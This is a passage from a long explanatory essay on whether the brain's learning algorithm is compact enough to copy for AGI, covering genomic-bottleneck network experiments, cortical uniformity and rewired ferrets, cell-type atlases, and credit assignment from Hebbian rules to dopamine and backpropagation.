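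Other parts of the 2019 paper are out of date. Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. LLMs have since done so by training on huge amounts of mostly unlabelled text, without innate circuits modelled on an animal's. Their training text contains far more language than any child hears, so Zador's question of how brains manage with so little experience is still open.

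### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador and his colleagues also simulated the bottleneck on a computer. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021) described a first version in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) published the full results under the same title. They used two artificial networks. The large "p-network" (for phenotype) does a task such as recognizing handwritten digits, and the small "g-network" represents the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a label, which in the simplest case is a string of ten binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the p-network.

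Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the large network on the task for a short while.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the weights that result.
3. Discard the large network's weights, generate new ones from the g-network, and start again.

The researchers repeated this loop 500 times for the digits. They describe the aim as minimizing J = E₀ + γH, where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice, they chose the g-network's size and then reduced the error. The g-network has far fewer adjustable numbers than the large network has weights, so it cannot memorize the weights and has to find regularities in them.

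| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Result before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | almost the trained level | – |

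With random weights, a network gets about 10 per cent of the digits or photographs right. In BeamRider, starting performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. The team also shuffled the generated weights for the digits, which kept their overall distribution but destroyed the pattern. The starting score fell to chance, which shows that the g-network had captured structure in the weights beyond their distribution.

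The compressed networks started out performing better than a network trained from scratch, but then improved along the same curve. Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that the bottleneck would keep whatever was most general, but the results were mixed. Starting weights adapted to digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes. Compressed starting weights from the colour photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, though they were encoded in 92 times fewer values. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent after 3.2 passes through the data and the uncompressed version after 4.8.

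In the most interesting case, a simulated cheetah earns reward for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs. With its network compressed a modest 4.9-fold, the cheetah ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, it adapted much sooner than an uncompressed network did, because it had no odd ways of moving to unlearn.

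These experiments show that a small genome can hold useful innate skills. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the brain's learning algorithm, because the g-network compressed what a network had already learned. The learning rule was ordinary gradient descent, which the researchers supplied by hand and did not count as part of the genome. The compression factors also depend on how oversized the large network was, and the researchers note that engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss. Step 2 also copies trained weights back into the genes, which real evolution does not do. The researchers acknowledge this and used the shortcut for speed.

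A factor of a few thousand is also far below 600,000. In *DNA to AI*, a press article from the laboratory, Diamond concedes that technology cannot yet match the brain's compression. In principle the method should do better on bigger networks, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label, but nobody has shown that it works at close to the scale of a brain.

### Work since the first experiments

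Real development is partly random, so some researchers have replaced fixed weights with probabilities. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version of the bottleneck in which the genome encodes a distribution for each weight. A sequel from Zador's laboratory, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), treats the randomness as an advantage because it makes individuals differ.

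In another approach, the genome specifies cell types instead of individual neurons. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites as an example a 2022 study by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to adjust only the probability that one cell type connects to another nearby. The resulting networks could do some computations and control movement without training. Specifying cell types is closer to biology than labeling every neuron, and it needs very few numbers.

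Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined the idea with repetition. Their network has to report facts about the last n digits in a stream of zeros and ones, such as whether their sum is odd. Each time the network masters one length, it gains another copy of the same module of 20 to 80 neurons, and only the connections between modules are new. If the researchers train those connections directly, the number of trained values grows in proportion to the length of memory and to the square of the module's size. With 80 neurons, each new link adds 6,400 weights. When a small g-network generates the links instead, the number of trained values hardly grows with memory length, and the networks still solved the tasks up to length 40. When the researchers added noise to the links, networks with larger modules withstood it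 better, whichever way the links had been trained. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, networks with generated links also withstood it better than networks with directly trained ones. This is a toy problem, but it shows how few extra trained values a network needs to grow once a good module exists. It provides less evidence about how hard that module is to find.

The most relevant extension would put the learning rule itself through the bottleneck. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) describes an early attempt, in which a small set of evolved rules adapts a much larger network. Shuvaev and colleagues say they have not yet tried searching for wiring and learning rules together.

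### What the egg cell adds

In 2025, a reader told Byrnes that the brain's algorithm must be too complicated to find soon, and raised two objections to the argument from the genome. The first was that parts of the algorithm might be outside the genes, in machinery of the cell or the womb that builds those parts as it goes along. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies that machinery too.

He is mostly right. An egg contains thousands of kinds of protein and RNA, but the mother's cells made them from her own DNA, and the child inherits the genes for them. Counting the molecules as well as the genes would count the same information twice. Many of these molecules are also ones that any cell needs, so they are unlikely to hold information specific to learning. The egg does contribute some extra DNA in its mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. This DNA is about 16,600 base pairs long,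 or 4 kilobytes.

In *Critique of Pure Learning*, a set of slides for a talk, Zador says the genome encodes "(almost) everything" an individual inherits, and illustrates this with Dolly the sheep. Dolly's makers removed the nucleus from an egg of one breed and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from another. A ewe of the egg's breed carried her, but Dolly looked like the breed that supplied the nucleus. So the differences between the breeds did not come from the egg or the womb. The experiment cannot rule out that eggs carry information common to all sheep, because both breeds would have it.

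It is unclear how much heritable information the egg carries outside its DNA. Such information would have to pass from egg to egg without DNA to specify it, and survive copying errors that natural selection could not easily correct. A few structures may do this, and chemical marks on DNA are a separate question. *Constructive connectomics* sets the limit at the information capacity of the whole fertilized egg, "genetic (and epigenetic)". This is safer than counting only the DNA, although nobody can state that capacity as exactly as the DNA's length.

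The womb's contribution is harder to test with Zador's evidence, because his foster mothers took over only after birth. Birds are a better test. A chick grows inside a shell with little more than warmth and air from outside, yet it can walk and peck soon after hatching, so a complicated brain can evidently form without ongoing instructions from the mother's body. Mammals might still get some information from the womb, but the womb is itself a product of the same genome.

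### Ideas packed into few bytes

The reader's second objection was that the genome's information is probably compressed. Well-compressed data look like noise, so the contents would be hard to predict or discover, and they might hold more ideas than a neat program of the same size.

The whole genome doesn't fit the description of a compressed file very well, because more than half of it is repetitive and most of it seems not to be under selection. The useful part could be much denser, and it is hard to read. Ponting mentions more than 400,000 conserved elements outside the genes, typically only 20 letters long, that nobody has explained. But Byrnes does not expect anyone to reach AGI by reading the genome. Neuroscientists can also study the brain it produces, where they can see the repetition in its layers, cell types and similar circuits. In this comparison, the brain is the unpacked file,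 though it also contains a lifetime of learned content.

A much stronger point is that the length of the DNA doesn't show how many ideas about learning the design contains. If each idea takes 10 kilobytes to specify, or about five printed pages, Kurzweil's 25 megabytes would have room for 2,500 of them. The real number could be three, if nearly all the space goes to reflexes, cell types and drives. The arithmetic refutes the people Kurzweil was arguing with, who expected trillions of lines of code, but it is consistent with AGI being a hundred Nobel Prize-winning discoveries away.

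## Whether the whole cortex runs one algorithm

The genome has room to encode a hundred separate learning mechanisms, but the brain would need far fewer if the cortex used the same ones everywhere. The cortex makes up most of the human brain and handles tasks as different as vision, speech and planning. If all its areas run roughly the same learning algorithm, researchers have to work it out only once, in whichever area is easiest to study.

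The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex runs one algorithm. He had found two decades earlier that neurons in the cortex form narrow vertical columns whose cells respond to similar things, and he suggested that a column does much the same job wherever it is. The visual cortex would then be visual only because signals from the eyes arrive there, and the motor cortex would control movement only because of where its output goes. Neuroscientists call this hypothesis cortical uniformity.

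### What could count as the same algorithm

Almost everyone agrees that areas of the cortex differ. Some parts have three layers of cells, most have six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. Areas also differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and the regions they connect to. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes treats all of these as differences in the hyperparameters, architecture and training signals of one learning algorithm. He thinks a researcher who really understood one area would be "well on their way" to understanding any other.

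That leaves a lot of room, because a defender of uniformity could call any difference a hyperparameter. Description length gives a stricter version. Suppose the shared part of the algorithm takes S pages to specify and each area needs d pages of its own. A cortex of 180 areas then needs

S + 180 × d pages.

If the shared algorithm takes 100 pages to specify (S) and each of the 180 areas needs 1 more page for its differences (d), the whole specification is 280 pages, and anyone who understands one area already understands a large part of it. If d is 80, the total is 14,500 pages, compared with 18,000 for 180 unrelated algorithms. The areas "share an algorithm" in both cases, but only the first kind of sharing would help much in building a cortex. These page counts are made up, and nobody has measured d.

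Byrnes has one anatomical argument that d is small. Three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex, but two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no series of useful programs between them. An artificial network can change gradually, since an engineer can shrink some of its layers to nothing and still have a working learner at every step. The argument is suggestive, but two patches of cortex could look almost the same under a microscope and still follow different rules for changing their synapses.

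### The rewired ferrets

If an area of cortex becomes visual because of its input, then auditory cortex should learn to see when it receives signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur's group tested this in ferrets, operating at birth, while the pathways from the eyes were still growing. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. Without touching the cortex, the surgeon damages the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into that part of the thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

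Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) recorded from single cells in the rewired auditory cortex and found response properties typical of visual cortex (*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*). Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked at how the cells were arranged (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*). In a normal visual cortex, a neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons tuned to the same angle form patches. At some points, patches for all the angles meet like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels, and its cells were as sharply tuned as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets.

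The map was cruder, though, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regular. Long-range connections inside the area normally spread from front to back in auditory cortex, but in the rewired animals they spread from side to side, as in visual cortex. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports that the layers of the area still looked the way they had before. The samples are small (Sharma and colleagues compared the maps of four rewired ferrets with those of three normal ones), but the differences in wiring are hard to explain if experience has no effect on it.

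A map in the cortex doesn't prove that the animal sees anything with it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000. They rewired only one half of the brain and used the normal half to teach the ferrets to go left for a light and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, whereas a ferret that experienced the light as a sound should have gone right.

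The researchers also checked which part of the brain was responsible. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light but still responded to sounds.

The rewired ferrets could also tell apart stripes of different widths, though they could not make out stripes as fine as a normal visual pathway can resolve. Some of this shortfall may come from the surgery rather than the auditory cortex. Researchers who did a similar operation on hamsters also found low acuity, and thought the most likely reason was a loss of retinal cells.

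Makin and Krakauer accept these results but reject the usual conclusion that cortex can take on any job. They argue that the auditory and visual areas had similar circuits to begin with. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in the fourth layer, local connections amplify them, and inhibition between neighbours sharpens them. The ferrets' auditory cortex may have applied its usual operation to a new input. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and has a different structure.

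This objection counts against an all-purpose cortex, but it is compatible with much of Mountcastle's view. Sur's group had itself suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever their input. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that two sensory areas work alike, but they offer only an analogy for planning and language, which matter most to anyone hoping to build AGI.

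### A learner and its teacher

Innate rewards could explain why squirrels and humans learn such different things even if their cortices run similar algorithms. Similarly, one program can learn chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes traces the innate rewards to the Steering Subsystem, which makes up less than 10 per cent of the human brain's volume and trains the rest.

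Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to what software engineers call business logic, code that handles specific requirements one at a time. Tax software might attach one form if the company is in Texas and another if its accounts exceed $500,000. These rules don't follow from a general principle, so someone has to write each one. Byrnes thinks the genome similarly has to list instincts individually, such as those that make a cold person get goosebumps or a hungry person less fertile.

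This division also explains why mammals have two visual systems. A mouse runs away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird diving at it. The genome could not easily attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. The brainstem therefore needs a simpler detector with fixed wiring. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell. Odour signals go both to the mushroom body, where flies learn associations, and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

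The earliest vertebrates already had a simple version of both parts, and Byrnes thinks the learner's share of the brain then grew in the more intelligent lineages. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of the brain in frogs, 45 per cent in crocodiles, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. His picture resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, but he doesn't claim that the learner is newer than the other part.

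### Evidence that the cortex learns from scratch

Learning from scratch and uniformity are separate claims, since a cortex with many different algorithms could still start out useless. But Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts uniformity should also accept learning from scratch, because it is hard to see how else one algorithm could end up doing both vision and language. Artificial networks show that learning can do this, since the transformer architecture can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on its training data.

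Newborns provide a more direct test, because if the cortex is useless until it learns, other parts of the brain must produce everything useful a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 1991 review by Morton and Johnson, which concluded that newborns rely mainly on structures below the cortex to perceive and move. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly during the first year and beyond. They think developmental psychologists often credit the cortex with things the brainstem does.

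This evidence is hard to interpret. Several well-known books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the response may not be imitation. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn, and even a newborn may have learned in the womb.

Neurons in the visual cortex of some animals prefer edges at particular angles before the animals have seen anything. This preference could be innate, or a learning algorithm could have produced it by training on the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. The second possibility makes it hard to refute the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. It also makes the claim less interesting, because a brainstem or retina that generates the right training data could give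 the cortex a head start almost as good as innate wiring.

Sharma and colleagues mention a harder case. In the visual cortex, cells that favour the left or the right eye form separate columns, and these can develop even if the eyes have sent no signals since an early stage. Some structure therefore appears without learning from visual input. Byrnes can reply that having structure isn't the same as being useful, since an untrained artificial network also has an architecture. That seems fair for columns, but it would be much less convincing for a circuit that recognized faces.

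### Wiring at random

Byrnes's most unusual argument concerns "pattern separation". Some brain regions take a set of signals and mix them in a very large number of different combinations before learning anything from them. This seems wasteful, but it makes the learning much easier. Suppose a neuron receives two signals, a and b, and should respond when exactly one of them is on. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can do this, because if each signal is strong enough to trigger the neuron alone, both together will trigger it too. If one of the mixing cells happens to respond only when both are on, the problem becomes simple:

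```
a   b   both   a + b - 2*both
0   0    0           0
1   0    0           1
0   1    0           1
1   1    1           0
```

The brain only has to learn the three weights in the last column (1, 1 and −2). It doesn't have to design the "both" cell, because with enough random mixtures some will be useful by chance, and the next layer can ignore the rest. Adjusting only one layer of connections avoids the difficult problem of sending error signals back through several.

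The cells that do the mixing are often tiny, numerous neurons called granule cells. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and they are also found in the hippocampus and in the fourth layer of many areas of the cortex. Kenyon cells in the fruit fly's mushroom body do the same job for odours.

Byrnes thinks each granule cell connects to a random selection of the inputs near it. If he is right, genes can't specify in advance what the next layer should do with a particular cell, because that cell carries a different mixture of inputs in every individual. The next layer would have to learn from scratch, even if natural selection would favour a head start.

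The evidence is good for flies, since genetically identical flies have differently connected Kenyon cells. It is fairly good for the cerebellum. If each of its 50 billion granule cells needed only one bit of individual instruction, the total would be about eight times the size of the whole genome. (A short rule could still produce regular wiring, so the arithmetic excludes only wiring that is both fixed and irregular.)

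The argument is weakest for the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most. Some cortical areas lack granule cells in the fourth layer, and connections from that layer to the ones above are not simply random, at least in the mature brain. Neighbouring cells in sensory areas also tend to respond to similar things, so a gene could carry useful instructions about a neighbourhood even if it could not pick out individual cells. With random wiring, the area would still have to learn fine details, but the whole area would not have to start out useless.

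### The case for specialized circuits

Many evolutionary psychologists reject learning from scratch. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker see the mind as a collection of evolved modules, each adapted to a problem such as recognizing faces or understanding other people's intentions. They can point out that the same functions are found in roughly the same parts of nearly everyone's brain, and that damage to one part can remove one ability, such as recognizing faces, without affecting others.

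Both facts also fit a cortex that runs one learning algorithm. The primary visual area may be where it is because fibres carrying visual signals end there, and the areas next to it then learn from its output. Damaging part of a trained network destroys whatever that part had learned. The consistent locations do show that the large-scale wiring is innate, but Byrnes already accepts this.

The 180 areas that Glasser and colleagues mapped in 2016 are also ambiguous evidence on whether the cortex runs one algorithm. We would expect two areas to differ in activity or connections even if they ran the same algorithm on different inputs. The map gives the number of areas in the formula above, but not the number of pages each area needs.

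Poor recovery from early brain damage is better evidence for specialization. If cortical areas were interchangeable, a baby who lost some of them in a stroke should recover well, because others could take over. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery from strokes around birth is often poor and that most patients have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose language areas on the left side speak normally, and brain scans show that they use the matching areas on the right. But those areas already help with language in healthy people, and damage to the right side can also impair language development.

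Another popular example is blind people, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read braille. In one experiment, disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their reading errors. But the pulses caused more trouble over the visual cortex than over the area for touch in the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex had merely become an extra area for touch. In later experiments, pulses over the visual cortex also disrupted the processing of word meanings. Makin and Krakauer also note that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other regions, so the experiments cannot establish what the visual cortex itself contributes.

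These cases undermine the idea that any piece of cortex can replace any other. They are weaker evidence against a shared algorithm, because an area can learn a task only if it receives the right signals and can send output to the right places. A child's spare visual cortex may fail to take over movement because it has no suitable connection to the spinal cord. But recovery from infant brain damage is not clear evidence that the brain's details are unimportant, since the good recoveries often seem to depend on a spare region with almost the same connections.

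Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean questioned whether the cortex is uniform in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014). They noted that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree whether the cortex repeats a single "canonical" circuit, or what such a circuit would do. They also saw little evidence that uniform architectures could account for everything the cortex does, even in simple mammals. Deep learning had succeeded at recognizing speech and images but made little progress in reasoning or understanding language.

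The success of LLMs has weakened the last point, as it did Yudkowsky's early view. The lack of agreement about a canonical circuit is still a problem for Mountcastle's side. The truth could also lie between these views, with the cortex having perhaps ten or twenty elementary operations that different areas combine in different ways. Researchers would then have more to discover than Byrnes expects, but far less than 180 separate algorithms.

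### Counting types of cell

Since 2023, defenders of a simple learner have had a new kind of evidence. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of brain cells. A computer then groups cells with similar gene activity, and each group counts as a cell type. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the first atlases of the whole mouse brain made this way, which contain thousands of types.

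The atlases showed the greatest diversity of neurons in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a small region deep in the brain), which was not where many neuroscientists had expected it. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, had estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types of cell. But different areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types with modest variations, as do different parts of the striatum and of the cerebellum. In the brainstem and hypothalamus, most of the small clusters of neurons have their own distinct types.

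Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with a power law, T = c × Nᵃ, where N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of types. They say that the exponent a is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many neurons would come with only 1.6 times as many types. With an exponent of 1.2, they would come with about 16 times as many. (These two exponents are only for illustration.)

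They explain this by what each part has to do. A learner can improve by adding copies of the same module, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. That would also explain how the cortex could double in size in the roughly six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Innate behaviours can't be expanded by copying one module. Swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. Circuits for thirst or nausea need different inputs and outputs, so evolution keeps adding specialized cells.

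Marblestone reads the evidence similarly in Asterisk, although he co-wrote the 2014 case against a single circuit. In his view, a learner needs only a generic, partly random scaffold and an algorithm that fills in the details, while a good teacher needs a lot of information about what a particular species should learn. He gives the example of fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a neuromodulator involved in reward. These neurons send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, so even a fly seems to train its learner with many separate signals. Marblestone also says Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

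The three accounts are not independent. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. The pattern in the atlases doesn't depend on anyone's theory, but the interpretation comes from a small group of people who talk to one another.

### What the counts can support

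A small number of cell types does not by itself imply a simple algorithm. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single kind of logic gate, because the complexity is in how they connect the gates. In the same way, the cortex could build many different circuits from a few types of neuron.

The comparison is a little unfair to Chen and Macosko, because an engineer can place each gate and the genome can't place each neuron. Growing neurons find their partners partly by molecular labels, so a region with fewer cell types has fewer labels to specify its wiring. The counts are therefore evidence that the cortex contains less innate circuitry per neuron than the hypothalamus does. But neurons can also find partners using their position, the time of their birth, and gradual differences within a type. Some labels may be present only while the brain is growing, so an atlas of adult cells would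 miss them.

The thalamus doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Chen and Macosko list it among the most diverse regions but leave it out when they define the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes says that one of its main functions is to form part of the cortex's learning algorithm. If so, some of the diversity belongs to the learning system, and copying the cortex might require understanding some of the thalamus's cell types too.

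Even a perfect count of the parts would not show how hard they are to understand. Anatomists have long known that the cerebellum has few cell types and a repetitive layout, yet there is still no consensus on whether all of it performs the same computation. The atlases make it more plausible that the cortex has a compact design, but they provide very little evidence about how soon anyone will work it out.

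### The half that AI builders would need

Building a brain-like AGI would require the Learning Subsystem, or at least the cortex and striatum, and a small part of the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this part probably includes an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training. Later, the system could seek information because it had learned that information is useful, and its builders might be able to switch the innate drive off.

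Curiosity alone may not be enough to guide an AGI's learning, because it could keep finding new patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have brainstem mechanisms that direct their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need something similar. It may also need signals that set learning rates or deliver rewards to only some parts of the network. He admits that it may need other things he hasn't thought of.

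Most of the remaining instincts seem as unnecessary for intelligence as the vomiting circuit. Byrnes includes even compassion and guilt, since some people who seem to lack them understand the world well. Developers could replace such drives with rewards of their own, such as an increase in a company's bank balance. If he is right, people could build AGI without first understanding most of the thousands of cell types in the atlases.

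The circuits behind innate drives could still delay an AGI that cares about people. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems are hard to align with human intentions partly because they lack the many competing drives that evolution gave animals, and recommend a full study of the cell types behind those drives. That study would be slow, because understanding one circuit in the hypothalamus may not help researchers understand the next. One good theory might be enough to explain the cortex, so a capable brain-like system could be ready long before anyone understands how to give it human social instincts.

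## How the brain decides which connections to change

Even if the whole cortex runs one compact algorithm, that algorithm needs a way to decide which connections to change. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, the brain gets one piece of negative feedback but has about 100 trillion synapses it could adjust. Most of them had nothing to do with the shot, some made it worse, and some kept it from being even worse.

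Working out which connections to change during learning is called the credit assignment problem. Engineers have a complete solution for artificial networks, and comparing the brain with it part by part shows most clearly what neuroscientists do and don't know. They have found many ways in which a single synapse can strengthen or weaken. But Mark Harnett, who runs a neuroscience lab at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in March 2026 that the field does not understand how the brain organizes those changes into efficient learning.

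### Rules a synapse can follow by itself

Hebb's idea that pathways strengthen with use fits into one line:

Δw = η · x · y

Here Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, and x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. If x is 1, y is 0.5 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the synapse strengthens by 0.05. Both activities are present at the synapse, so a cell could easily carry out this rule. But the rule is unstable, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse again. Erkki Oja showed in 1982 that with a simple limit on the synapse's growth, the neuron learns the pattern along which its inputs vary most. However, such a neuron learns whatever is common in its inputs, whether or not this helps the animal.

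In the late 1990s several laboratories found that the order of firing matters too. A synapse tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and to weaken if it fires just after. For a lead of t milliseconds, the strengthening is roughly

Δw = A · e^(−t/τ)

With A = 0.01 and τ = 20, an input spike that arrives 10 milliseconds before the cell fires adds about 0.006 to the connection's strength, and one that arrives 40 milliseconds before adds about 0.001. The rule makes sense because an input that arrives just before a cell fires may have helped make it fire. But most of the measurements come from brain slices or cells in a dish, where experimenters pair the spikes dozens of times. The results also vary with the firing rate and the position of the synapse. And the rule's time window is too short to connect the swing of a racket with a ball that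 lands a second later.

### A third factor

One way to bridge the delay is for each synapse to keep a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace, after both of its neurons have been active. The trace changes nothing by itself. If a third signal arrives before the trace has faded, the synapse changes in proportion to both:

Δw = η · M · e

M is the strength of the third signal, which could be a pulse of dopamine, and e is what remains of the trace. Suppose the trace starts at 1 and halves every second. A synapse that was active one second before the dopamine arrived has a trace of 0.5, and one that was active three seconds before has a trace of 0.125. With η = 0.1 and M = 0.8, the first synapse strengthens by 0.04 and the second by 0.01. If dopamine drops below its usual level instead, M is negative and both synapses weaken.

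In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found good evidence for a rule that explains how a late reward can affect the synapses that helped produce it. In slices of mouse striatum, dopamine enlarged recently active synapses only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity. The experiment did not show what exactly the dopamine signal measures.

### The dopamine story

The best-known answer came from AI. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which lets a program learn from rewards that arrive late. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come and calculates an error at every step:

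δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

In this formula r is the reward that has just arrived. (The full version also multiplies V(next) by a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.) Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and the program corrects its estimate halfway each time:

```
                     error at the light   error at the juice
first trial                 0                    1
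second trial                0.5                  0.5
third trial                 0.75                 0.25
after many trials           1                    0
juice withheld              1                   -1
```

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same sequence from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice, and if no juice came, they paused when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the match in 1997, and it is still the best-known case of an equation from AI fitting the behaviour of brain cells.

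In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard extended the theory that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. AI researchers had improved temporal-difference learning by having programs learn the distribution of possible rewards instead of the average. If brains do this too, dopamine neurons should differ in how large a reward has to be before it counts as better than expected. In recordings from mice rewarded with drops of unpredictable size, the team found that some neurons fired above their normal rate even for fairly small drops, while others did so only for large ones. The team could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from these responses.

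In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the whole account by proposing that animals learn backwards. In their theory, when something important happens, the brain works out which events tend to come before it, and dopamine marks the events important enough to trigger this process. One of their tests gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, which the standard theory gives no reason to expect. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, rather than carrying the error itself. Defenders of the older theory reply that it can explain many of the awkward results if the model includes the animal's expectations during the wait between trials. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because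 researchers can choose those expectations after seeing the data.

The dispute matters less to someone building a brain-like learner than to neuroscientists, because all the rival accounts are already explicit enough to program and a builder could try each one. The harder problem is that dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. Harnett says learning from such broadcasts works but is inefficient, because all the synapses get basically the same signal. That is somewhat overstated, since even a fly has separate dopamine signals for different compartments, but a few dozen signals are still very few for billions of neurons.

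A broadcast can train a network if every neuron varies its activity at random and keeps the variations that came before a good result. With 100 neurons varying independently, each is responsible for about a hundredth of the variation in the result, so detecting one neuron's effect takes on the order of 100 attempts. With a million neurons, it takes on the order of a million. People don't need a million serves to improve at tennis, which is one reason to suspect that the cortex uses a more efficient method.

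### Backpropagation with numbers

Artificial networks solve the problem by calculating a separate error for every neuron. A network with one input, two hidden neurons (A and B) and one output can illustrate this. The input is 1, and its connections to A and B have strengths 0.6 and 0.4. The connections from A and B to the output have strengths 0.5 and −1.0.

```
A      = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
B      = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4
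output = 0.5 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.4 = −0.1
error  = output − target = −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.0
```

The output is too low by 1.0. To find each hidden neuron's share of the blame, backpropagation multiplies the error by the strength of that neuron's connection to the output:

```
A's share = −1.0 ×  0.5 = −0.5    so raise 0.6 to 0.65
B's share = −1.0 × −1.0 = +1.0    so lower 0.4 to 0.30
```

The learning rate is 0.1. The same step changes the two output connections in proportion to the activity of A and B. The first goes from 0.5 to 0.56 and the second from −1.0 to −0.96. The new output is 0.65 × 0.56 − 0.30 × 0.96, or about 0.08, closer to the target of 0.9. In a deeper network, the program repeats the multiplication layer by layer back to the input.

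B has to be less active because its connection to the output is negative, but nothing at B's incoming synapse indicates this. If both neurons received the same signal to be more active, and their incoming connections each rose by 0.05, the output would fall from −0.1 to −0.125.

### Why neurons seem unable to do it

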